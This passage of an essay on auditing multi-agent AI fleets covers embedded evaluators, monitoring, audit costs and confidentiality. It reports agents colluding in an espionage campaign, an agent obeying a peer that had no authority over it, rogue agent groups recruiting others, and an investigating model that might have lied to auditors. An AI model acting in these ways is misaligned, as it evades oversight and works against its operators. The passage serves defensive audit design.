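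Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers should have the same access as employees, because tests run shortly before release could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. Access does not guarantee independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with the company, as Tom's Guide notes.

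On 26 August, the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson is research strategist, published four lessons from recent incidents. The first is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member seems safe. The espionage campaign supports this, because each agent's part looked harmless. An auditor therefore has to examine the fleet as a whole as well as each agent.

Many agents can go wrong together, either because ideas spread between them or because they encounter the same trigger in a shared environment. Anderson wants monitors to come from a different model family than the agents, so that the same trigger is less likely to affect both. The two causes need different remedies. Blocking a channel can stop an idea from spreading, but it can't stop a trigger in a file that every agent reads.

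Anderson also expects groups of rogue agents to develop more ambitious goals over time. Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, and the groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the more persistent ones. The evidence for this is mixed, since the July agents stayed focused on their test. An auditor can look for this trend in a given fleet by repeating the second check at intervals to see whether the list of unassigned goals grows.

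Developers want to train agents to cooperate on assigned tasks without colluding on others, and to resist exploitation without fighting other agents. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to one another. Agent 31 in the shop example showed the same weakness when it obeyed agent 12, which had no authority to assign it work. An audit should therefore also establish whose requests each agent may follow.

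### Objections to deeper audits

Companies worry that outside evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and logs may also contain customers' personal information. The test of OpenAI's monitoring therefore took place on OpenAI's premises, where staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. But OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed, CNA reports. Such terms protect secrets, but the public cannot judge what is missing. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would legally protect certain confidential information but let a public body compel its disclosure to investigators.

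Cost is a stronger objection to auditing every fleet than to keeping good records. METR estimates that the model use in the August inquiry alone would have cost about $400,000 at public prices, which few operators could pay for a routine check. But storing instructions, delegation links and identifiers for every task costs far less than reconstructing them later. Only fleets with a serious incident or several independent warning signs would need reruns and outside investigators.

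The third objection is that people can no longer read the logs themselves. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, according to Krishnan. The August investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, because they considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the analysis was "very credulous".

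An AI reader from another model family would reduce the risk of collusion, but it might be just as easily misled. Auditors can measure how often it is wrong by adding tasks of known origin to a copy of the logs and checking whether it traces them correctly, or by having people check a random sample of its conclusions. If people check 200 and find 20 wrong, the overall error rate is probably between about 7 and 15 per cent. Auditors should also record the direction of the errors, because a reader that often credits the operator with an agent's ideas will make a fleet look more obedient than it is.
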